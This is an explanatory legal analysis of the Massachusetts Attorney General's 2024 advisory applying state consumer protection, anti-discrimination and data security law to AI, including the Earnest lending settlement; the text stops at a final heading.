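# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 Advisory on Applying State Law to AI

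## What is the advisory, and what legal force does it have?

On April 16, 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell published the *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection ... Laws to Artificial Intelligence*, a four-page document addressed to developers, suppliers and users of AI. It explains how three existing state laws apply to AI: the Consumer Protection Act (Chapter 93A of the General Laws), the Anti-Discrimination Law (Chapter 151B) and the data security law (Chapter 93H). It also briefly discusses federal law. The advisory creates no new duty. Campbell's position was that existing duties bind companies that use AI as they bind any other company, and she said "my office intends to enforce these laws accordingly". The quotation comes from a press release of the same day, which the National Consumer Law Center republished (NCLC,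 2024).

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, who represents it in court and sues on the public's behalf when businesses break consumer or civil rights law. In Massachusetts, the attorney general is elected. The law firm Orrick told its clients in *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024) that no state attorney general had issued such guidance before. It also stressed that attorneys general have broad power because they can sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which are loosely defined. The attorney general therefore has good reason to announce in advance how she interprets those terms.

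Campbell's office acknowledged that AI has no settled definition and borrowed one from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. The office also included generative AI, which produces synthetic text, images, audio or video, and "algorithmic decision-making systems". The advisory therefore covers a lender's scoring model as well as a chatbot.

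President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but this changes little for Massachusetts. The office had copied the order's wording into a footnote and adopted it for the advisory's purposes, and the order had taken its definition of AI from a federal statute, which a president cannot repeal. The legal duties also don't depend on the definition, since a deceptive sale is unlawful whether or not the product counts as AI. The revocation does mean that the order cited in the advisory no longer has the backing of current federal policy.

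### Chapter 93A and its remedies

The Massachusetts legislature enacted Chapter 93A in 1967. Section 2 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce. The legislature did not define "unfair" or "deceptive", but it directed courts to take guidance from how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, and the federal courts interpret the same words in section 5 of the FTC Act. It also let the attorney general make regulations interpreting the ban, as long as they do not conflict with those federal interpretations.

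The federal guidance is persuasive but not binding. According to MCLE's *Ch. 93A Rights and Remedies* (2022), a handbook for practitioners, Massachusetts courts have held that they need not "strictly adhere" to federal interpretations. Still, changes in federal policy can matter in Massachusetts. When the FTC proposed a policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment with 20 other attorneys general.

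Enforcement usually starts with an investigation. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 6*, an attorney general who believes that someone is breaking the law may take testimony under oath and examine any relevant documents, with at least ten days' notice. The notice must name the statute and the general subject of the inquiry. A company that ignores the notice risks a civil penalty of up to $5,000 under section 7 (SLIHCQ Database, *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 93A, § 7*). For AI, this investigative power may matter more than any fine, because the attorney general can demand a model's test results, which a rejected loan applicant has no way to see.

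The attorney general may then sue under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4* for an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. Consumers may sue under *Section 9*, and businesses under *Section 11*.

| Who sues | What the court can order the defendant to pay | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general (section 4) | Restitution; up to $5,000 per violation; costs of investigation and litigation; up to $10,000 for each breach of a court order | For the $5,000 penalty, the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unlawful; five days' notice before suit, except in urgent cases |
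| Consumer (section 9) | Actual damages or $25, whichever is greater; double to triple for a willful or knowing violation or a bad-faith refusal to settle; attorney's fees | An injury; usually a written demand 30 days before suit |
| Business (section 11) | Actual damages; double to triple for a willful or knowing violation; attorney's fees | A loss of money or property; conduct primarily and substantially in Massachusetts |

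The statute allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, which can add up quickly when the same conduct reaches many people. In *Commonwealth v. AmCan Enterprises*, the Massachusetts Appeals Court (1999) dealt with 2,345,000 mailings that counted as at least that many violations, for a maximum penalty of about $11.7 billion. A penalty that large is unlikely because the judge sets the amount, but violations could be counted the same way when software repeats one misleading statement to every customer.

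Consumers can also bring class actions, which combine enough $25 minimum claims to justify a lawyer's time. If a company responds to the demand letter with a reasonable written offer within 30 days and the consumer refuses it, the court can limit the recovery to that offer. Consumers don't have to send the letter to a company that has no place of business or keeps no assets in Massachusetts, as is true of many software vendors. In suits between businesses, a defendant who argues that the events took place mainly outside Massachusetts has to prove it.

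### The office's reasoning

Campbell's office based its case on an imbalance of knowledge between businesses and consumers. AI systems are complex, and consumers often cannot tell when a business is using one. They also lack the skill and opportunity to test systems that make decisions about them, and businesses use AI so widely that consumers "cannot meaningfully opt out of most AI use cases". Sellers promise that their systems are accurate, fair and effective, but also call AI a "black box" whose workings they cannot fully explain. The office concluded that these companies keep selling products they know have shortcomings.

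This argument has some merit. A seller who claims not to know how a product reaches its results is in a poor position to vouch for them, and under section 4 the availability of a penalty depends on what the seller knew or should have known. But the office generalized about the market. It cited no study or case to show that developers vouch for their products' results while claiming not to know how the products reach them, and it did not distinguish a vendor who publishes error rates from one who advertises perfection. In court, the attorney general would have to prove what a particular defendant promised and knew.

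The attorney general's regulations define "product" to include intangible goods and services, so the term covers AI software. The office also argued that novelty and complexity do not exempt AI from the statute, because the legislature meant the statute's standard "to grow and change with the times". The phrase comes from *Nei v. Burley*, a 1983 decision of the Supreme Judicial Court, Massachusetts's highest court.

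*Nei* was a real estate case, unrelated to technology. The buyers of a house lot in the town of Carlisle found that it was wet, had to truck in fill for the septic system, and sued the sellers and their broker. They lost on every point, including their argument on appeal that they had a right to a jury on their Chapter 93A claim. The sentence that the office quoted comes from the court's explanation of why they had no such right, where it observed that the legislature had left "unfair" and "deceptive" open enough to cover wrongs unknown to the older common law. Under the holding, a judge would also decide whether the conduct in an AI case was unfair or deceptive, and the parties would have no right to a jury on that question.

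### Statute, regulation and advisory

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Purity Supreme, Inc. v. Attorney General* (1980), which the office did not cite, is a better precedent for applying old rules to new machines. In 1971 the attorney general issued a regulation requiring shops to mark a price on every item. Six years later the grocery chain Purity Supreme opened a warehouse store in Salem where about 81 percent of the items had no marked price, because a computer at the checkout read their barcodes. No such system was on the market when the attorney general wrote the regulation. The attorney general also knew of no shopper who had lost money because of the store's system.

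The court held that the attorney general's regulations have the force of law, like those of other state agencies. It rejected Purity's argument that a power to make regulations "interpreting" the ban was only a power to issue opinions and guidelines. It also held that the attorney general may use regulations to prevent unfairness before it harms anyone. The court said the legislature had chosen open-ended words to reach business practices not yet devised, and it gave computerized pricing as a prime example.

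To give the price rule this force, the attorney general had to give public notice and hold a hearing under the State Administrative Procedure Act. The attorney general may not prohibit what a state statute expressly permits or ban acts that have no potential to be unfair or deceptive. Courts give a regulation within those limits the same deference as a statute, and a challenger must show that no conceivable ground supports it.

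Campbell's office followed no such procedure for the advisory, so far as the document shows, and called the result guidance. The advisory is therefore a nonbinding opinion, which is how Purity wanted the price rule to be classified. Nobody can be liable for violating the advisory, so the attorney general would have to prove a violation of Chapter 93A, a regulation, or another statute that the office enforces.

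The advisory may still carry some weight in court. The *Purity* court also said that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule unless the reading is arbitrary, unreasonable or contrary to the rule's plain terms, and much of the advisory interprets the attorney general's own regulations. It is unclear whether a judge would extend that deference to a few lines of informal guidance. The advisory could also serve as evidence of notice, because a company that continued a listed practice after April 2024 would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to know the practice was unlawful.

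### Who can contest the office's reading

A company that receives a demand for documents can ask the superior court, the state's main trial court, to narrow the demand or set it aside. It must do so within 21 days or before the date in the notice, whichever comes first. A company that the attorney general sues can argue in the same court that the advisory misreads the law. Defendants in private suits can make the same argument, sometimes in federal court, where judges can refer a disputed point of Massachusetts law to the Supreme Judicial Court.

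A company would find it harder to challenge the advisory in its own lawsuit than in defending against one brought by the Attorney General. Purity sued for a declaration that the price rule was invalid, and in *American Shooting Sports Council, Inc. v. Attorney General* (1999) the high court sent several disputed regulations back to the Superior Court for a ruling on their validity. Those plaintiffs were challenging binding rules, whereas a company that sued over the advisory would first have to persuade a judge that a statement of opinion had affected it.

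Courts sometimes read the attorney general's rules narrowly, and two decisions bear on regulations cited in the advisory. In *Knapp Shoes, Inc. v. Sylvania Shoe Manufacturing Corp.* (1994), a shoe seller sued its manufacturer after soles came loose on three percent of the shoes. The Supreme Judicial Court held that the warranty regulation, which Campbell's office would later cite against unfit AI systems, protects consumers and does not apply in suits between businesses. A firm that buys a faulty AI tool can still argue that the breach of warranty was unfair on general principles, but it cannot rely on the regulation. In *Limoliner, Inc. v. Dattco, Inc.* (2016), the same court let a coach company rely on a different rule, about written records of vehicle repairs, because the attorney general had defined "customer" to include corporations. The court noted in passing that judges disagree on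 whether the general consumer regulations cover business disputes. The rules in doubt include the one that Campbell's office used to treat violations of other protective laws as violations of Chapter 93A.

Many disputes will end without a court ruling. *Section 5* of Chapter 93A lets the attorney general accept an assurance of discontinuance instead of suing. This is a written promise to stop the practice, often with a payment. The office files it with the Superior Court in Suffolk County, and a later breach counts as initial proof of a Chapter 93A violation. The 2025 settlement with the lender Earnest took this form, so it produced no judicial opinion on the office's reading of the law.

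### "Are" or "may be"

The advisory and the press release, both issued on April 16, differ in how firmly they state that reading. The advisory states that the listed practices, from false advertising to deepfake fraud, "are 'unfair and deceptive'" under section 2. The press release says that nearly the same practices "may be considered" unfair and deceptive. The advisory is also less definite about breaches of the anti-discrimination law, which it says "may constitute" violations of Chapter 93A.

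"Are" is fair where a practice matches the text of a valid regulation, since the regulation has already settled the matter. "May be" is more accurate for the AI examples the office added itself, because no court has yet agreed with them. A compliance officer would still be wise to treat those examples as violations when planning, though a defense lawyer will argue that they only may be.

The office states in the footnotes that its list of practices is not exhaustive and that the advisory does not cover every law that might apply to AI or every use of it. A company therefore cannot assume that a practice is allowed because the advisory doesn't mention it. The office also expected to amend or expand the document as AI and the law developed, but it does not appear to have done so by late 2026. State law may change before the advisory does. Smith (2026) reported in *State says resident data is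 safe with state AI tool* that state lawmakers were still considering new bills on AI and data privacy in October 2026.

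## Which AI practices does the advisory call unfair or deceptive, and on what grounds?

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office lists six AI practices as unfair or deceptive and cites a regulation for each. The regulations come from the office's *940 CMR 3.00* (2014), a set of general consumer rules that date in part from 1971. The cited rules do not mention AI, so the strength of each item depends on how well the rule applies to AI products.

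Where no regulation applies, judges use general tests, which appear in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Klairmont v. Gainsboro Rest., Inc.* (2013). They can find a practice deceptive if it could plausibly have changed what someone chose to do. To decide whether a practice is unfair, they consider whether it comes close to an established legal concept of unfairness, whether it is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers.

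### False advertising and defective systems

The advisory first lists false advertising of an AI system's quality, value or usability, and gives the example of a supplier who claims that a system has a function it lacks. This closely follows regulation 3.02(2), which bans advertisements that create a false impression of those same qualities. A seller who secures the first contact with a buyer through deception breaks the rule even if the buyer later learns the truth, so an accurate contract does not excuse a false advertisement.

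The advisory next lists supplying a system that is "defective, unusable, or impractical for the purpose advertised". The office cited regulation 3.02(4)(d), which is a poor fit because it belongs to a rule against bait and switch, in which a seller advertises one product in order to sell the customer another. Under the rule, delivering a defective product is one sign that the seller did not make the original sale in good faith. But a company that delivers a bad chatbot and has no other product to sell isn't using bait and switch.

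The office's better authority for this item is *American Shooting Sports Council, Inc. v. Attorney General*, a 1999 case about the attorney general's safety and performance rules for handguns, which included a ban on models prone to accidental discharge. A trial judge blocked most of the disputed rules because she thought Chapter 93A dealt mainly with how merchants market products and with economic harm. The Supreme Judicial Court disagreed and lifted her order. It reasoned that a sale is unfair or deceptive when the buyer reasonably expects a product to be safe and to work as similar products do, but in ordinary use it performs in "a deviantly unsafe or unexpected way".

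The court added that this is especially so when the average user cannot detect "latent performance inadequacies", or when warnings cannot avoid them. It gave the example of a power lawnmower. Everyone knows that a mower has dangerous blades, and a seller can warn about them, but the same is not true of a mower that blows up or cannot adequately cut grass. The grass-cutting example is more relevant to AI, because most faulty AI systems do their job badly without physically injuring anyone. The point about hidden defects also applies, because a model's faults can be much harder to notice than a mower's. If a model misjudges job applicants, this may be apparent only to someone who can compare thousands of decisions.

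The decision has limits as a precedent because the court was ruling on the attorney general's power to write regulations and did not hold any seller liable. But it based that power on earlier decisions about individual sales, including sales of a defective car, a modular home and a roof, so the reasoning should carry over to lawsuits. The court also said the attorney general may not restrict a lawful product merely because people would be better off without it.

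Campbell's office restated the rule as a duty to ensure that an AI system "performs as intended". The court had asked what buyers reasonably expect, which can differ from what a developer intended, since a system may miss an ambitious design goal and still meet buyers' expectations. The law firm Troutman Pepper gave its clients a more practical version in *Massachusetts Issues Advisory Opinion With Implications for Private Equity Firms*. The firm told developers to make sure their systems work as claimed, particularly where they do not know or control how the AI generates its results.

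### Misrepresentation and untested claims

The third practice is misrepresenting an AI system's reliability, safety, condition or manner of performance. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office singled out the claim that a system is fully automated when people do some or all of the work. It also listed six claims that are misrepresentations if the seller has not tested and verified them:

- The system performs a function as accurately as a human.
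- It is more capable than a human at a given function.
- It is superior to products that do not use AI.
- It is free from bias.
- Bad actors cannot easily misuse it.
- It complies with state and federal law.

On this reading, a vendor could break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true. The regulation that the office cited, 3.05(1), does not mention testing. It bans claims with the "capacity or tendency or effect of deceiving buyers" in any material respect, including claims that deceive by leaving out relevant information. The office's reading therefore holds only if a seller who claims human-level accuracy implies that someone has measured it. Most buyers would probably infer that.

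The office did not cite two rules that would have supported its position more directly. The retail advertising rules in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* (2024) prohibit sellers from making factual claims without "sufficient information upon which a reasonable belief" in their truth could rest. Regulation 3.16(2) prohibits withholding any fact that might have led a buyer not to buy. Poor test results are such a fact, and the absence of any tests arguably is too.

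Vendors may answer that some of these claims are opinions. In a dispute over roofs that shattered, a federal trial judge treated a manufacturer's statements about its product as opinion that could not support a lawsuit, according to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts. Vendors could raise the same defense for "superior to non-AI products," whereas a stated error rate is plainly a factual claim. "Free from bias" is harder to classify, because statisticians measure bias in several incompatible ways and a product can pass one test while failing another.

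### Breach of warranty

The fourth practice is offering an AI system for sale or use in breach of warranty. Regulation 3.01 defines the term broadly, and a seller can give a warranty without using the word:

- **Merchantability.** A merchant implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes and would pass without objection in the trade.
- **Fitness for a particular purpose.** This promise arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment.
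- **Express warranty.** Any factual claim, description or sample that becomes part of the bargain creates one.

Regulation 3.08(2) then makes it unfair and deceptive to break any of these promises.

The office also cited the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Maillet v. ATF-Davidson Co.* (1990) for the general rule that a breach of warranty violates Chapter 93A. John Maillet operated a printing press at work. Someone had removed its safety device shortly after installation, and he never saw a warning sticker on the machine. In April 1980 he restarted the press with his hand still inside, and it crushed his hand. A jury awarded him $100,000, and the trial judge found that the manufacturer had violated Chapter 93A by failing to warn of the danger.

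The Supreme Judicial Court agreed. It held that Maillet could sue even though his employer had bought the press, and that a company can violate Chapter 93A without intending to. Both points could help people harmed by an AI system that someone else bought. But the jury had found the manufacturer negligent, so the court did not decide whether a careful manufacturer violates Chapter 93A when its product breaches a warranty. In 2016 a federal trial court in Massachusetts, citing *Maillet*, stated that a breach of warranty is enough for a consumer's suit. If so, diligent testing would not protect the developer of an unfit consumer product from such a suit.

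The "ordinary purpose" of a general-purpose chatbot is hard to define, because people use the same chatbot to draft letters, write code and ask about symptoms. The office did not address the question. A vendor could argue that the ordinary purpose is to produce useful text on request, which a chatbot can do while sometimes being wrong. The handgun decision gives this argument some support, because the court measured a product's danger against what ordinary consumers already know, and many users know that chatbots make mistakes. A buyer has a stronger case when a vendor sells the chatbot for a specific job, such as preparing tax returns. The regulations' term "product" covers services, but the implied warranties apply to "goods", and a vendor may argue that a chatbot subscription is a service.

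The office's example of a breach is a system "not robust enough to perform appropriately in a real-world environment" compared with a testing environment. Models commonly do somewhat worse on new data than in tests, so a gap alone cannot be a breach. The legal question is whether the product is fit for use. A system that scores 98 percent in tests may still be fit if it scores 96 percent in practice, but it may be useless if it scores 60 percent.

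The 1994 shoe case, in which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court limited the warranty regulation to consumers, shows how a judge might decide how many defects breach a warranty. The buyer pointed to evidence that the trade accepted defects in one percent of shoes, and the trial judge found a breach where three percent were defective. AI vendors have few such agreed tolerances, so each side would probably need an expert witness to say what the trade accepts.

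Disclaimers offer little protection against consumer claims. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Steven C. Jacobs vs. Yamaha Motor Corporation, U.S.A.* (1995), the buyer of a new $5,162 motorcycle took it back to the dealer 15 times in a year. Yamaha had disclaimed all implied warranties as far as the law allowed. The court held the disclaimer unenforceable because a Massachusetts statute prevents makers of consumer goods from excluding or limiting those warranties. It also let the buyer sue Yamaha directly and upheld damages of $8,500, which the trial judge had tripled.

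That statute covers goods that people buy mainly for personal, family or household use. A company that buys an AI tool has less protection and can agree by contract to limit its remedies under Chapter 93A. Such an agreement would not bind the attorney general.

A specific disclosure is more useful to a vendor than a general disclaimer such as "we make no warranties," which gives a buyer no information about the product. Disclosing that "we tested this only on English-language records," for example, changes what a reasonable buyer expects from the product.

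### Deepfakes, voice clones and fraudulent chatbots

The fifth practice is misrepresenting audio or video of a person to draw someone into a business transaction, or to obtain personal information by posing as a trusted business partner. The office's examples are deepfakes (recordings or images altered to show someone else), voice cloning and chatbots that fraudsters use. It again cited regulation 3.05(1), but that regulation covers only product claims that could deceive buyers, so it applies to only some of these cases. It covers a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but a cloned voice that tells a clerk to transfer money to a supplier may not be a claim about any product. Chapter 93A's general ban on deception could still apply if the fraudster acted in trade or commerce.

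In a footnote, the office quoted an FTC blog post stating that federal law can apply to a company that makes, sells or uses a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or sole purpose. This theory would extend liability beyond the scammer to the maker of the voice-cloning software. The office did not say how a court should tell such a tool from an ordinary one that criminals misuse.

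### Does breaking another law break Chapter 93A?

The last item on the advisory's list is failing to comply with Massachusetts laws "meant for the protection of the public's health, safety or welfare". The advisory quotes only part of the Attorney General's regulation 3.16(3), which also requires that the law be "intended to provide the consumers of this Commonwealth protection". Without that requirement, the item would cover a large share of the state's laws.

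*Klairmont* narrows it further. In 2007 Jacob Freeman, a Northeastern University student, fell down an unlit staircase hidden behind vinyl strips at the back of a Boston bar and died two days later. The defendants had built and rebuilt the stairs without permits and had knowingly violated the building code for more than twenty years. His parents sued on behalf of his estate, and the trial judge awarded them about $6.7 million after tripling the damages.

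The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the finding of liability but ordered the judge to recalculate the damages. It held that breaking another law violates Chapter 93A only if the conduct is unfair or deceptive and takes place in trade or commerce. Negligence alone is not enough, and the court expected very few building code violations to qualify. This one did because the defendants had exposed customers to a known danger for years to save money.

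The advisory's last item is therefore too broad. A company that misreads a technical rule has probably not violated Chapter 93A, while one that knows its AI system is breaking a consumer safety law and keeps selling it probably has. Lower courts may not always observe this distinction. In *Mass. Appeals Court Clarifies Chapter 93A Application In Landlord-Tenant Disputes* (Mondaq, 2025), the lawyers David Thomas and Angela Bunnell read *133 W. Main St. Realty v. Kimball* as treating a breach of the state sanitary code as an automatic violation of Chapter 93A, despite *Klairmont*. That ruling may matter less outside housing, because the attorney general's landlord-tenant rules mention the sanitary code by name.

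### The link to federal law

Regulation 3.16(4) treats a violation of the FTC Act or another federal consumer protection statute as a violation of Chapter 93A. This matters to consumers because they cannot sue under the FTC Act. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office wrote only that selling or using AI in breach of such statutes "may be" a violation of Chapter 93A. To show the FTC's views on AI, it cited a 2022 report to Congress, two blog posts from February and March 2023, and a 2024 regulation against impersonating governments and businesses.

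The FTC has probably removed the two posts from its website. According to Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites*, *WIRED* reported in March 2025 that the agency had removed four years of business guidance posts, including material on AI. The two posts date from those four years. The news site Common Dreams reported further deletions of AI articles, which the FTC did not explain.

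Removing a post does not change the law. The posts were never binding, section 5 of the FTC Act remains in force, and the FTC cannot repeal a regulation by taking down a web page. But Chapter 93A directs courts to the FTC's interpretations, and a defendant can now argue that the posts no longer reflect those interpretations.

The FTC's enforcement decisions are better evidence of its current position. It still pursues false claims about what AI can do. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* reports that Workado agreed in April 2025 to settle allegations that it had made misleading performance claims. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted the agency to treat lawbreaking the same way whether or not a company used AI, which is close to Campbell's approach.

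The FTC has retreated on holding toolmakers liable. It set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of supplying a tool for generating fake reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The advisory's footnote on tools "effectively designed to deceive" therefore has less federal support than it had in 2024.

### An example: tenant screening

Suppose a vendor sells landlords a tenant-screening tool that it advertises as "bias-free" and "95% accurate". The vendor tested the tool only on old rental records, and it does worse on real applicants. A landlord uses it to reject someone who would have paid the rent on time.

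| Practice | Vendor | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| False advertising | Likely, if the 95% figure gives a false impression of the tool's quality | Only if the landlord repeats the claim in its own advertising |
| Defective system | Possible, if the tool falls well below what buyers reasonably expect | Unlikely, because the landlord does not supply the tool |
| Misrepresentation | Very likely, because the vendor lacks adequate tests for either claim | Only if the landlord makes misleading claims to applicants |
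| Breach of warranty | Likely, because "95% accurate" can be an express warranty | Doubtful, because the landlord gives applicants no warranty on the tool |
| Deepfakes and similar fraud | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Breach of other protective laws | Possible | Possible, chiefly under anti-discrimination law |

Under Regulation 3.05(1), the 95 percent figure can be deceptive even if the tool did score that on the old records, because buyers may not know where the figure came from. The score also may not show that the tool can identify tenants who won't pay. If 5 in every 100 tenants fail to pay, a tool that approved everyone would be 95 percent accurate.

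The landlord would have a harder time suing the vendor than the table may suggest. A landlord that rents apartments as a business cannot use the consumer warranty regulation and would have to show under general principles that the vendor acted unfairly. Its contract with the vendor may also limit what it can recover. The rejected applicant may be able to sue without having bought anything from the vendor, since Maillet had not bought the press that injured him. The applicant would have more difficulty proving that the tool's error caused the rejection.

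The landlord has fewer duties under the list, although the office's wording on warranties covers the "use" of AI as well as its sale. The regulations count a renter as a buyer, and their definition of a product includes real property. A landlord who tells applicants that its screening is impartial is therefore making a product claim to prospective buyers and needs some basis for it. A landlord who says nothing about the tool is still responsible for the decisions they make with it, and a score that disadvantages a protected group may violate Chapter 151B.

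## How do discrimination and data security law apply, and what has enforcement shown?

The rejected tenant in that example would probably rely on Chapter 151B, the Anti-Discrimination Law, which covers jobs, housing and some kinds of credit. The Attorney General reads section 4 as prohibiting developers, suppliers and users from deploying AI that discriminates against residents because of a legally protected characteristic, such as race or age. The prohibition includes algorithmic decisions that use "discriminatory inputs" and produce "discriminatory results", such as those with the "purpose or effect" of disadvantaging a protected group.

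### Purpose, effect and *Lopez*

"Purpose" covers a landlord who sets a screening tool to reject people from a particular country. "Effect" covers disparate impact, where a rule or model that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. The office cited *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, a 2012 decision in which the Supreme Judicial Court read section 4 as banning practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Black and Hispanic police officers had sued over a state exam for promotion to sergeant. The court let them proceed against the state agency that prepared the exam, although the agency did not employ them. The office did not mention this part of the decision, but it may be important for AI, because a software company that scores job applicants for an employer is in a similar position to the agency.

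A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular practice produces a marked disparity between groups. Second, the defendant can answer that the practice serves a real business need, which in hiring means that it predicts how well people do the job. Third, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the need as well and do less harm. This third step may be easier with AI than with a written exam, because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate and compare their effects on different groups.

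The office did not define "discriminatory inputs". The phrase could mean race itself, a seemingly neutral fact that correlates with race, or biased decisions in a model's training data. The office also joined inputs and results with "and", which seems to leave out a model that produces disparate results from unobjectionable inputs. Disparate-impact law does not require a discriminatory input, so a plaintiff would do better to rely on *Lopez* than on the advisory's wording.

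The advisory's summary is also broader than the statute. Each paragraph of section 4 covers particular transactions and groups, and a plaintiff has to find one that fits, so someone who was refused a student loan cannot rely on a paragraph about employment.

### Using Chapter 93A for discrimination, and the limit for employment

A violation of Chapter 151B can also support a Chapter 93A claim, through the regulation on breaches of other protective laws, if it meets the conditions the court set in *Klairmont*. One condition is that the conduct takes place in trade or commerce, which includes lending and renting.

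Chapter 93A usually does not cover disputes between employees and their employers. In *Manning v. Zuckerman* (1983), the Supreme Judicial Court held that an employee could not sue an employer under section 11 over such a dispute, because employment is a private relationship rather than trade or commerce. The advisory does not mention this limit. A job applicant rejected by an AI résumé screener would therefore normally file a complaint under Chapter 151B with the Massachusetts Commission Against Discrimination, and has 300 days to do so. *Manning* gives the screener's vendor less protection, because the vendor sells software in ordinary commerce. If the vendor tells employers that the product is free from bias, Chapter 93A covers that claim like any other sales claim.

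### Personal information and Chapter 93H

The advisory has only a short paragraph on data security. The Massachusetts Attorney General expects developers, suppliers and users to safeguard the personal information in their AI systems and to give notice of breaches. Chapter 93H expressly lets the attorney general enforce it through Chapter 93A, so the legal basis for using Chapter 93A is firmer for data security than for discrimination.

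A state regulation, 201 CMR 17.00, sets out the detailed duties. Anyone who holds residents' personal information must keep a written security program suited to the size of the business and the data it holds. The business must choose vendors that can protect the data and require them by contract to do so. It must also control who has access, and encrypt the data on laptops and when sending it over public networks, where technically feasible. After a breach, the owner of the data must notify the attorney general, the state's consumer affairs office and the affected residents as soon as practicable.

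These rules are easy to apply to common uses of AI. A lender that uploads loan files to an outside company's chatbot needs a contract that requires the company to protect the files, and a developer that trains a model on such files must secure the training copy. The rules are harder to apply when a model memorizes an account number and repeats it to a stranger, and the office did not say whether that would be a breach requiring notice.

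Chapter 93H also defines personal information narrowly, as a resident's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identity card number, or a financial account or card number. Conversations with a chatbot about depression would not qualify unless they included one of those numbers. The office would have to challenge the misuse of such conversations as unfair or deceptive under Chapter 93A itself.

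### Reasons for refusing credit

The advisory ends with the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Massachusetts Attorney General stated that these reasons must be accurate and specific even when a model makes the decision. A lender that doesn't know why its model rejected an applicant therefore cannot lawfully guess at the reasons in its notice.

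The office cited Circular 2023-03 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. The circular warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample forms when the real reason was not listed. The CFPB (2025) withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a treatise page from the consumer law group NCLC, notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The duty to give the real reason comes from the statute and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not remove it.

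### What the office alleged against Earnest

Two months later Campbell's office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student lender, in a case about discrimination and refusal notices. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations. The office had investigated Earnest's underwriting (how it approves and prices loans) and its targeted advertising, but none of the claims in the settlement concerns targeting.

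Earnest's automated process had three stages. At the first two, "prescreen decline" and "quick decline", the company applied what it called "knockout rules", minimum conditions that an applicant had to meet. At the third, a model produced a risk score, which Earnest used to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

Until 2018, employees could override these recommendations. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them, and they kept no regular record of exceptions. An underwriter could give better terms to an applicant who worked at a top law firm even if the model's score would have meant a higher rate. Employees discussed their own biases in internal messages, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes.

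The clearest claim of disparate impact concerns the Cohort Default Rate, a U.S. Department of Education measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Until September 13, 2017, Earnest used the rate of an applicant's college in its model for refinancing student loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. The office alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, but it did not publish the size of the gap.

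Until June 30, 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. It did so at the first stage, without considering whether they could repay. The office alleged that this created a "risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin, a more cautious claim than the one about college default rates. Earnest could have answered that Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status when assessing their ability to collect a debt.

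Earnest employees who declined an applicant by hand had to choose one to three reasons for the refusal notice from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational factors that the models used, and if the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later deployed a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision.

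Finally, the office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest had designed a later model for new student loans partly to replicate decisions from its older refinancing process, so any bias in those decisions could carry over. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one.

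### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest agreed to pay the $2.5 million within 30 days. The attorney general can spend the money on payments to consumers or on other lawful purposes, so the settlement does not guarantee anything to a refused applicant. Most of its other terms, as the Massachusetts Attorney General set them out, concern how Earnest manages its models:

- **Testing.** Earnest must test its underwriting models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint.
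- **Inventory.** It must list each model's algorithms, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results.
- **Oversight.** An internal team with a named chairperson must supervise the models, and employees must be able to report suspected bias without repercussions.
- **Refusal notices.** Earnest must have methods to ensure that its underwriting models are interpretable and to check the reasons on every notice.
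- **Banned practices.** It may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank in any model, refuse applicants automatically for lacking a green card, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.
- **Reports.** After a first review and any corrections, Earnest must report to the office, and then report annually for three more years.

Some of these terms go beyond the alleged violations. Earnest can no longer use school rank, although the office did not allege that this had harmed any protected group. Earnest must also use interpretable models in underwriting, which rules out the "black box" that Campbell's office criticized in the advisory. This requirement is stricter than ECOA, which lets lenders use any model as long as they can give accurate reasons for their decisions.

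### How much the settlement proves

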